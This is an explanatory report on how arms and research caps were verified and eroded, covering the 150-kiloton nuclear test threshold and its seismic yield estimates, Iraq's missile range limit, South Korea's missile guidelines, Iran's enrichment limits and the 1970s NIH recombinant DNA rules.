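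The bias correction is necessary because rock conditions differ between test sites. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 study by Congress's technical advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, reports that geological activity has left unusually hot and possibly partly molten rock deep beneath the Nevada site, which absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, stands on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. An explosion there therefore produces a larger seismic signal than an equal explosion in Nevada, and applying the Nevada formula without a correction would overestimate its size.

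The United States had learned this from one of its own tests, the 80-kiloton LONGSHOT explosion of 1965 on Amchitka, where the rock also transmits P waves well. When seismologists put LONGSHOT's magnitude into the Nevada formula, they got a yield of 300 kilotons. On Evernden and Marsh's equation, an error that large corresponds to a magnitude difference of about 0.46.

Seismologists could estimate the correction for the Soviet sites without knowing the yield of any Soviet test. One method used Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and lose little extra energy to the hot rock beneath Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared P waves with Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet explosions. The uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did, and the two agreed best with a correction of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya. A separate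 method used arrival times, because hot rock delays P waves as well as weakening them. Arrival times at a Soviet station in Semipalatinsk also pointed to a correction of 0.45.

### What "factor of two" meant

When the treaty was signed, American officials considered their estimates accurate to within a "factor of two". As seismologists later used the term, this means that if a test really yields 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates will fall between 75 and 300, and about half between 118 and 190. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought this was good enough because they expected to notice a series of tests above the cap, and did not think a single unnoticed violation would bring much military benefit.

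The Reagan administration described the same uncertainty differently. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who led the American team in the testing talks, told Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The figures are correct as the ends of a range, but they made it sound as if the Soviet Union could routinely test at twice the cap without being caught.

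The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. The chance of this happening in every test was about 1 in 1,600 for two tests and about 1 in 64,000 for three. A cheater could not choose the direction of the error, and a 300-kiloton test was just as likely to be measured at more than 600 kilotons. Each additional test would make it more likely that at least one would look like a clear violation.

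This reasoning works only for random errors, which vary unpredictably from one test to the next. A systematic error, such as a wrong bias correction, affects every test at a site in the same way. If American estimates had consistently been too low and the Soviet Union had known this, it could have tested above the cap with little risk.

The best way to correct systematic error was to calibrate each site by recording the seismic waves from a few explosions of known yield there. The 1974 treaty required both sides to exchange the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Some senators would not ratify because they doubted the yield estimates, so the data that could have improved those estimates did not arrive until June 1988. Heritage had warned that such data might make the estimates worse, because the Soviet Union could supply false yields that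 made all its tests look smaller. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that many experts doubted the value of data that nobody could check independently.

Random error was easier to reduce. Besides P waves and Rayleigh waves, seismologists can use Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. Because the errors of the three methods are largely independent, they tend to cancel out when combined. If each method has an uncertainty factor K, and there are Z independent methods, the combined factor F is

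F = K^(1/√Z)

If one method alone has an uncertainty factor of 2, combining two such methods reduces it to 1.6 and combining three reduces it to 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that most seismologists thought new methods would reduce the uncertainty for Soviet tests near the cap to a factor of about 1.5. It estimated that calibration could reduce this further to 1.3, which had already been achieved in Nevada. Officials kept quoting a factor of 2, partly because the government had not formally adopted the combined methods.

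### The charges against the Soviet Union

In 1976 the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration later protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's yield estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh put the adopted correction at 0.2, although evidence available at the time pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

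The choice greatly affected the results. The largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had a magnitude of about 5.8 just after the cap began, rising to 6.2 over the following years. Evernden and Marsh's equation gives these yields for the two magnitudes.

| Bias correction | Yield at magnitude 5.8 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kilotons | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (adopted in 1977) | 110 kilotons | 355 kilotons |
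| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's estimate) | 55 kilotons | 175 kilotons |

With the smaller correction, the later tests looked like serious violations. From 1981 until 1990, the US government repeatedly charged that the Soviet Union had "likely" breached the cap.

Heritage argued for believing the charges. Its central argument did not depend on the exact correction, because waves from tests at the same site pass through the same rock, so seismologists can compare those tests with each other. According to Heritage, the 1977 change had cut the estimates roughly in half, which brought the early tests within the cap. Within a year, readings from the same site had nearly doubled. If the early tests had been near 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been near 300. For the later tests to be legal, the Soviet Union must have spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted yield, which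 Heritage found very hard to believe.

Heritage also counted 15 Soviet tests since 1978 with estimated yields substantially above 150 kilotons. It pointed out that the Soviet Union was deploying new missiles with large warheads and would want to test them. It also accused the Soviet Union of breaking other arms treaties, including the one from 1963. Heritage worried that if the United States changed its method each time Soviet tests grew, the Soviet Union could keep testing at about twice the yield the Americans estimated.

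The rise in magnitude was real, but the full correction puts most of it below the cap. On Evernden and Marsh's figures, the largest early Soviet tests yielded only about 55 kilotons, possibly because the Soviet Union had recently finished its own large tests, as the Americans assumed. Even after the full correction, the five largest later tests average about 175 kilotons, slightly above the cap. Evernden and Marsh suspected that local rock properties or slight errors in the formula explained the excess, but they had not shown this. They also saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150.

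Other evidence favoured the larger correction. US intelligence estimates that did not rely on seismic data put the yields of the warheads on new Soviet missiles of the mid-1970s between 300 and 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 gives yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for the five Soviet tests most likely to have been trials of these warheads, which is too large for any known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 gives 400 to 500 kilotons.

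The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could be estimated at above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many also seemed to exceed the cap. Some estimates above the cap are unavoidable if a country tests close to it, because about half the estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion will be slightly too high. The agency concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. Van der Vink directed that study, so it does not independently confirm his later article with Paine, but Livermore's analysts had also found no evidence of cheating. The Soviet Union may have exceeded the cap slightly, but the evidence does not support Heritage's claim that it was probably testing at two to three times the cap.

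### Measuring at the test site

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaties around CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), a method of measuring yield at the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, shortening it. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second, which shows how fast the shock wave is expanding. Analysts estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

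The administration said CORRTEX would measure Soviet tests above 50 kilotons to within a factor of 1.3, provided they took place in familiar kinds of rock. Van der Vink and Paine objected that it was no more direct than seismology, since both methods infer the yield from movement in the ground. For a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable also changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Estimates for Piledriver, an American test of 62 kilotons, ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons, depending on which part of the recording analysts used. They could get close to the true yield by using a narrower stretch of data, but they needed experience of similar rock and similar explosions to know which stretch to use.

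CORRTEX also required advance notice and foreign staff at the test site, which made it useless for finding secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some in the government welcomed these limitations. They hoped that time spent on a method irrelevant to a complete test ban would make such a ban easier to resist. His account supports Van der Vink and Paine's view that CORRTEX was a delaying tactic. They had reason to suspect one because they wanted a complete ban, but Gaffney opposed it. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using the cable only to calibrate each test site with one or two explosions and leaving the rest to seismologists.

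The two countries tried the methods together in 1988, when each allowed the other's scientists to measure a test on its territory. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada for the American test. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured that explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the cap. Under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", the Soviet news agency Tass reported that Soviet seismic stations far from the site had measured 140 kilotons, as planned.

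The American ambassador to the talks, C. Paul Robinson, replied that the test had clearly been below the limit. He was probably right, since a reading of 163 kilotons for a 140-kiloton explosion is well within a factor of 1.3. The test showed how easily a legal explosion could look like a violation, even when measured from a few metres away, though a single explosion could not show which method was better. The United States had been treating similar readings of Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

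By then Soviet secrecy about the test sites had begun to ease. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council made a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakhstan site. American universities and the US Geological Survey later helped to build a larger network across the country. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Stations in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from those recordings all agreed with the published figures to within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small, but the results matched what the seismologists had predicted.

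In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the cap. The two governments finished new verification rules that included measurements at the test sites, and on 25 September the Senate unanimously consented to both treaties. Since the cap took effect, the United States had carried out about 220 underground nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. The cap limited the size of the tests, but both countries continued to develop new warheads.

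### From the cap to an unfinished ban

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate's vote, so inspectors had almost no Soviet tests left to check under the new rules. The main reasons the Soviet Union stopped testing had little to do with the treaty. In February 1989, two underground tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive material into the air, and a large protest movement demanded that the site be closed. Kazakhstan closed it in August 1991.

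Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the moratorium permanent if the United States joined, but Reagan declined. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, which Russia continued under Boris Yeltsin. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That September, the US Congress suspended American tests until July 1993, allowed no more than 15 from then until the end of 1996, and banned them after that unless another country was still testing. No burst of large tests followed the cap, because testing stopped before either side tried to withdraw from it.

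The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. President Clinton signed it that September, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Opponents argued that it would hold back the modernisation of American weapons and that other countries could cheat without detection. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. As of September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023.

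The comprehensive ban has not legally replaced the 150-kiloton cap because it is not in force. In practice, the moratoria have made the cap irrelevant. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017, and it was never a party to the American-Soviet treaties.

The moratoria are voluntary and have recently come under strain. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary denied that the United States planned to resume them, and by late September 2026 it had not done so. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia had also threatened to resume testing, and that Russia and China deny Trump's claim that they have carried out tests. Experts cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that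 if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same, and that this would help them catch up with American knowledge.

The current accusations concern hidden explosions rather than tests above 150 kilotons. A country can muffle an underground test by setting it off inside a large cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. China is alleged to be conducting such tests in secret. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives in a tunnel, meant to help the United States recognise them. The Trump administration is also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

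## What happened when missiles and enrichment plants neared their caps?

Seismometers could measure a Soviet nuclear test from thousands of miles away, but a missile's range or the purity of uranium is harder to measure from abroad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to enforce a cap on missile range. South Korea accepted a cap on its missiles in exchange for technology from the United States. Iran accepted inspectors and a cap on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

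### Iraq's 150-kilometre limit

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, along with its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had just fired longer-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. It could keep shorter-range missiles because 150 kilometres is roughly the outer limit for a battlefield weapon, according to the Associated Press report *U.N. Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles* (Hanley, 2003).

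The same missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so it has no single range. In 1987, during the war with Iran, Iraqi engineers modified the Soviet Scud missile to reach 650 kilometres, partly by reducing its payload, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion.

Inspectors therefore limited the hardware as well. In 1994 Rolf Ekéus, head of the first UN inspection body, told Iraq that its new liquid-fuelled missile could not be more than 600 millimetres in diameter. Iraq had proposed widening it from 500 to 750, and his analysts saw no justification for such a wide body on a missile meant to fly less than 150 kilometres. A 1997 letter prohibited Iraq from using the engines of certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic missiles. Inspectors also limited the mixers for solid propellant to 210 litres. According to UNMOVIC's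 *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003), a review by the second inspection body, workers therefore needed five batches to fill one motor of the Al Fatah missile and struggled to keep the quality consistent.

The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In June 2001 Iraq's minister for military industry approved a 760-millimetre version of the liquid-fuelled missile, the Al Samoud 2. Flight tests began that August, and the army received its first missiles in December.

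Iraqi engineers said the narrower missile had been unstable and that a diameter of 760 millimetres let them use airframe parts from a cruise missile. The Iraq Survey Group thought the stability argument was probably a pretext for making room for more fuel, although it found no evidence that Iraq planned to add another tank. The engineers' explanation was at least partly true, since the group also reports that Iraq abandoned the narrower missile because it was unstable.

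### The ruling on the Al Samoud 2

Iraq reported the excessive ranges itself. In December 2002, soon after the inspectors returned, it gave them a declaration of some 12,000 pages that included its missile tests. The Al Samoud 2 had flown further than 150 kilometres in 13 of 40 tests. In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* (Blix, 2003), Hans Blix, who headed the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), gave the longest flight as 183 kilometres.

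Iraq argued that the missile would not fly as far when loaded with a warhead and guidance system, and it assured Blix that the final version would stay within the limit. Aaron Karp, a missile specialist at Old Dominion University, told Hanley that the Iraqis "have a point". The naval treaties had dealt with a similar problem by defining a standard load for warships. Iraq and the UN had agreed on a payload of 300 kilograms for the Al Samoud design, but the Iraq Survey Group found that the Al Samoud 2 carried 280 kilograms.

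In February 2003, Blix assembled missile experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, Britain and the United States rather than ask for more test flights, which he had already told Iraq to stop. Blix explains in *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter* (2003) that specialists from four countries had each run a computer simulation of the missile's range, using data Iraq had supplied. The panel agreed unanimously that the missile could exceed 150 kilometres. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) put this more strongly, describing all variants as "inherently capable" of doing so.

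The ruling applied the cap to what the design could do, regardless of how Iraq said it would load the missile. This was strict, but otherwise a government could have shown inspectors a heavy warhead and fitted a lighter one in wartime.

The experts were more cautious about the Al Fatah. It had flown as far as 161 kilometres, while Iraq gave its range as 144. The panel wanted better data before deciding, and the inspectors left Iraq before they could get it.

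Victor Mizin, a former inspector, told Hanley that the Al Samoud 2's extra range "isn't particularly worrisome". He saw the ban mainly as a way for the UN to assert control while the Bush administration was threatening war and calling inspections ineffective. The breach was small in military terms, since no test exceeded the limit by much more than 30 kilometres. But Iraq had also ignored the limit on diameter and imported about 380 engines in violation of the arms embargo.

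Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, their warheads and engines, the equipment for making and testing them, and all the design documents and software. He also ordered it to destroy two casting chambers for making large solid-fuel motors, which Iraq had repaired after earlier inspectors had them destroyed. Iraq could keep the basic launch vehicles, but inspectors would tag them and monitor their use.

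Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March. By 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads under supervision, according to a joint statement published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2003). The inspectors left the next day because war was imminent. UNMOVIC's *SC Briefing Notes 6 June 2003* (2003) reported that Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it had declared as deployed, but that half the warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact. Iraq fired about five of the remaining missiles at the invading forces, then withdrew the weapon because it kept failing.

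### What the inspectors found and what they missed

The inspectors were more accurate than the intelligence agencies on the main question, whether Iraq had much longer-range missiles. American and British reports cited satellite photographs of expanding factories as signs that Iraq might be developing missiles with ranges of over 600 miles. Inspectors went inside the buildings and found no violations. They also found no sign of the Scuds that both governments suspected Iraq of hiding. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had probably had no Scuds since 1991.

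Missiles are easier to monitor than many other weapons because they require factories, test stands and flights, but plans for them are easier to hide. The wider body left room for two of the imported engines side by side, so UNMOVIC considered whether Iraq might build a longer-range missile that way. It found no evidence of an attempt. The Iraq Survey Group later obtained drawings from August 2000 of missiles with clusters of two or five such engines. The two-engine missile might have flown about 500 kilometres and the five-engine missile about 1,000. Design work continued into 2002. The minister responsible said he had kept one copy of the drawings and ordered the rest destroyed so that UNMOVIC would not find them.

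Iraq tested an undeclared missile in 1993, while inspections were under way. It also kept its engineers employed and most of its factories intact by working on missiles within the 150-kilometre limit. The Iraq Survey Group thought this work left Iraq able to return quickly to longer-range missiles, though it had no indication that this was the work's purpose. This ability was a form of overhang that is hard to avoid if a cap leaves part of a technology legal.

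Inspectors at factories could not stop illegal imports either. A later review by the United Nations (2006) found that Iraq had bought the engines through state and private trading companies. Export licences had slowed but not stopped Iraq's purchases before 1991. The review recommended combining export controls with notification of sales and inspection inside the country.

### South Korea's missile guidelines

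In 1979 the United States gave South Korea missile technology on condition that it limit the range and payload of its ballistic missiles. *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021) says the United States, which had nuclear weapons stationed there at the time, wanted to discourage the country from building its own nuclear force. The limits were meant to keep South Korea's missiles too weak to carry a nuclear warhead.

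The guidelines were still secret when they ended, and accounts of them differ slightly. The Arms Control Association's *Biden and Moon Discuss North Korea* gives the original range limit as 150 kilometres, but most other accounts give 180. The limits changed as follows.

| Year | Limit on ballistic missiles | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km, with up to 500 kg | American technology in exchange for restraint |
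| 2001 | 300 km, with up to 500 kg | North Korean missiles, and entry to an export-control group |
| 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, or more weight at shorter range | North Korean missiles, and a wish to reach the whole peninsula |
| 2017 | 800 km, with any payload | North Korea's sixth nuclear test |
| 2020 | No change, but solid-fuel space rockets became legal | South Korea's space programme |
| 2021 | None | South Korea's wish for independence, and a more equal alliance |

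The export-control group was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members voluntarily restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States thought South Korea wanted to join to gain access to other members' rocket technology and to escape the 180-kilometre limit so that it could reach targets throughout North Korea.

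The 2001 agreement raised South Korea's missile cap to the MTCR threshold. According to the Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* (2001), the new range covered most targets in North Korea, including Pyongyang. South Korea could also build civilian rockets of any range and longer-range missiles for research. It joined the MTCR that March.

Range and payload are as hard to separate here as they were in Iraq. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Long Bow* points out that some missiles carry a smaller payload over a longer range, but engineers can easily modify them to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Exporters therefore had to judge the range and payload a missile could have after modification, as well as those its maker advertised.

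The 2012 agreement used the same trade-off to loosen the cap. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that a missile flying 800 kilometres could carry 500 kilograms, while one flying no more than 300 could carry three times as much. The new range covered the whole peninsula, since 800 kilometres is the distance from Busan, in the far south, to the north-eastern corner of North Korea. From bases in central South Korea, a missile could carry over a ton and still reach many targets in North Korea.

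Arms Control Wonk's *RoK Missile Rationale Roulette* (2012) criticized the new limit, suggesting that the change pleased South Korea's ruling party in an election year but few people outside the country. But the threat from North Korea was real, and the United States could not easily ask an ally to keep missiles too short-ranged to respond to it.

South Korea also had a legal alternative, because the range limit did not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft. Nautilus describes a South Korean cruise missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres, five times the ballistic limit at the time, though with a restricted payload. As with cruisers under the naval treaties, the cap held back one type of weapon while a related type advanced.

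The guidelines restricted only ranges above 800 kilometres by the time Presidents Joe Biden and Moon Jae-in ended them in May 2021. Former prime minister Chung Sye-kyun celebrated the return of "missile sovereignty" after 42 years. In 1979 the United States had wanted to keep South Korea from building nuclear weapons, and South Korea had not built any. But the guidelines were only one possible reason, since South Korea had also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and relied on American protection.

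### Why Iran's cap was more than a percentage

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by separating out the heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent.

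Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent comes early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 3.67 per cent, a plant must remove roughly 800 of the other atoms. Reaching 60 per cent means removing about 180 more, and going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing only about four more.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They first assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

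V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work equals the total value of the material leaving the plant minus that of the material entering it. Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium, discards waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and returns the leftovers from later stages to the start once they have fallen back to the natural level. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent then takes about 193 units of work, divided as follows.

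| Enrichment reached | Share of the work already done | Units still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 73% | 52 |
| 20% | 92% | 16 |
| 60% | 98% | 4 |

A large enough stockpile at 3.67 per cent would therefore put a country nearly three-quarters of the way to weapons-grade material without breaking a cap on enrichment level. For this reason the deal also limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. That amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. The deal allowed Iran to enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1.

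The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, an interval known as the breakout time. By a rough calculation, the three limits produced about that interval. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for a bomb, which is the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of work. If each IR-1 does about 0.9 units a year, the permitted centrifuges do about 4,550 and would need 14 months. Using the permitted stockpile saves about 940 units, which brings the time down to just under a year.

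With an unlimited stockpile at 3.67 per cent, the same centrifuges would take only about four months. Starting with 42 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, they would take about nine days. A real plant would take longer because its operators would have to rearrange the centrifuges, and building a usable weapon takes further time. Still, the enrichment percentage alone is a poor measure of how close a country is to a bomb.

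### Inspection in Iran and the end of the limits

The deal gave IAEA inspectors regular access to Iran's enrichment plants, where they used electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. The inspectors also monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the supply of uranium ore concentrate, so to run a secret plant, Iran would have had to hide a whole chain of production. If Iran disputed a request to visit another site, settling the dispute could take up to 24 days.

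The limit on centrifuge numbers was to last ten years, and those on enrichment and the stockpile fifteen. Monitoring of centrifuge production was to continue for twenty years, and that of ore concentrate for twenty-five. Breakout time would therefore have begun to shrink legally after ten years, while inspectors could still monitor much of the programme. Supporters of the deal thought the delay was valuable, while opponents objected that Iran could build a large enrichment industry simply by waiting.

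Neither side followed the schedule to its end. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was within its enrichment limits. Iran kept to those limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile limit and then the 3.67 per cent cap. It announced both steps, and inspectors confirmed them within days. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. Inspections revealed the breaches early, but they could not replace the sanctions relief that had given Iran a reason to comply.

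Iran also reduced inspectors' access from February 2021, so they knew less about its centrifuge production as its stockpile became more dangerous. The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the United States then bombed the main enrichment plants. The inspectors lost access to the damaged sites, and in November 2025 the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to the stockpile.

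## How did biologists restrict recombinant DNA work, and why were the restrictions eased?

Governments set the limits on missiles and enrichment, but in 1974 a group of American biologists proposed limits on their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which had not harmed anyone. A voluntary pause on some of this work led to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and then to detailed rules from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978.

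### What biologists feared

Bacteria carry some of their genes on small loops of DNA called plasmids. To make recombinant DNA, a scientist uses the same enzyme to cut open a plasmid and to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. The cut ends stick to each other, so a piece of frog DNA can join the loop. The scientist puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the frog DNA every time it divides. The result is still almost entirely a bacterium. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the added DNA at less than one part in a thousand.

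The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists feared that a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and spread this way.

Biologists also feared that the work could cause cancer. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard of the plan from Berg's student, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. The danger to people was unclear. Some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and by 1973 the available records of several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, but nobody had yet done a thorough study.

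Two years later the technique had become much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described how an enzyme could splice DNA from different sources. Boyer had already used it to join two plasmids that each carried resistance to a different antibiotic. The scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

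### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In the July 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

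No law backed this moratorium, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, also found no known violations. The moratorium lasted only seven months and allowed most other experiments, so scientists gave up fairly little by observing it.

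About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, attended the Asilomar conference, and Berg chose the final list. Sixteen reporters could attend on condition that they published nothing until it ended. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a quarrelsome meeting. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without strict new categories of experiment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the work had absolutely no hazard. He also promoted using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

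On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that the government might take over the rules. Fredrickson, who was NIH director when the agency issued its guidelines, thinks this made them more determined to agree among themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next day, only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, said he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

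*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work resume, with precautions matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Precautions would be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. Berg and colleagues recommended that some experiments still wait, including those using more than 10 litres of culture to grow organisms that might make harmful products. They reasoned that large experiments seemed riskier than small ones, but did not explain why they chose 10 litres.

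### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. The final guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and were stricter than the statement, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains how they worked.

Each permitted experiment required specified levels of physical and biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory followed the ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures, and P3 kept air flowing into the room so that microbes would not drift out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists handled everything through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

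Biological containment depended on the organism used and had three levels. EK1 required the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which does not usually establish itself in a healthy gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the DNA that carried the new gene, and show in laboratory tests that the gene would very rarely survive outside special conditions. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Physical and biological containment were meant to back each other up if one failed.

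The table shows the levels for some "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist inserts a random mixture of fragments from another organism's DNA.

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4, or P3 with the safer organism | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
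| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

Primate DNA required the strictest containment because it was the most likely to contain viruses or genes that could affect people. A scientist who first purified a bird gene to 99 per cent and showed that it was harmless could reduce either containment level by one step.

These rules set conditions on how to work rather than caps, but they could have much the same effect. By January 1977 NIH had not certified any organism as EK3, so primate shotgun experiments needed a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

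The guidelines also prohibited six kinds of experiment:

- using DNA from dangerous pathogens or from certain cancer viruses
- inserting genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
- releasing organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes drug resistance that they were not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a treatment less useful
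- growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products

The last of these was a true cap on scale, using volume as a proxy for the number of organisms that could escape. NIH considered EK1 bacteria unlikely to spread if a worker swallowed a few hundred or a few thousand, but a large vat would hold far more. The cap did not cover harmless products, and the advisory committee could make exceptions for experiments of direct benefit to society.

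### Local committees, a city council and Congress

The lead scientist on each project was responsible for following the rules. Universities had to set up committees to check laboratories and certify that they met the required standard. Applicants for NIH grants had to describe the hazards and their precautions, and the scientists who reviewed the applications checked both. An institution that broke the rules could lose its grants. NIH did little policing of its own, and its recombinant DNA office described itself as "desperately understaffed".

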